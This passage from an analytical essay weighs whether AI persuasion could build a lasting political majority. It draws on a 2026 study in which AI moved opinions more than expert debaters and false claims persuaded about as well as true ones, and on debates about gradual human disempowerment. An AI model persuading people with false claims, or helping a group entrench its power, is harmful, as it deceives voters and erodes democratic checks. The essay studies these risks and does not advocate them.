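The hidden majority in the persuasion example needs 15 of the 24 people in each middle group, about 63 percent, to change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how realistic this is. In its opinion experiments, British adults rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages about it with an AI or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing.

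The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

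Of the people who opposed a policy at first, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI. If an AI changed the minds of the same share of people in both middle groups, about 47 or 48 percent of people would win on both issues, just short of a majority.

Most of the effect faded, though. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. If the changes of mind in the example faded at the same rate, only about 38 percent of people would still win on both issues, compared with 36 percent at the start. The calculation is rough, because an average shift on a scale is not the same as the share of people who change sides,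 but it suggests that one conversation per person would not create a permanent majority.

But people may talk to chatbots many times, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that if all sides use the same few systems, the companies that build them could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In some cases, persuasion needs to last only until the polls close. Fidesz entrenched itself with a two-thirds majority from one election. An AI that produced a brief majority for new rules would not have to keep anyone persuaded once the rules were in force.

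Even brief persuasion may be hard to achieve nationally. The participants in the experiments were paid, and they read long policy messages that most voters would probably avoid.

### New issues

Riker thought that losers could always look for an issue that divides the winners. AI could supply several, including unemployment, surveillance and the ownership of AI companies. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disempowerment without serious opposition. He argues that the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas people who see a threat organise against it, and others organise against those people. Different political systems would also adopt AI at different speeds, so he expects the path to branch and perhaps reverse. He offers historical parallels as illustrations and does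 not claim that AI will follow any of them exactly.

This is probably the best reason to doubt that any one group could rule forever. It is especially strong now, because governments still need people to work, pay taxes and vote, so strikes and elections can hurt them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that leverage to shrink and think a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it starts. If so, opposition would have to succeed before people lost their leverage.

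New issues are also less likely to overturn a policy than to bring down a government. In the country that banned gambling, a party might win power by promising to tax AI companies, and its majority might include many people who want to gamble. The party could replace every minister, but the payment system would still block every bet unless the new government had the authority and ability to change it.
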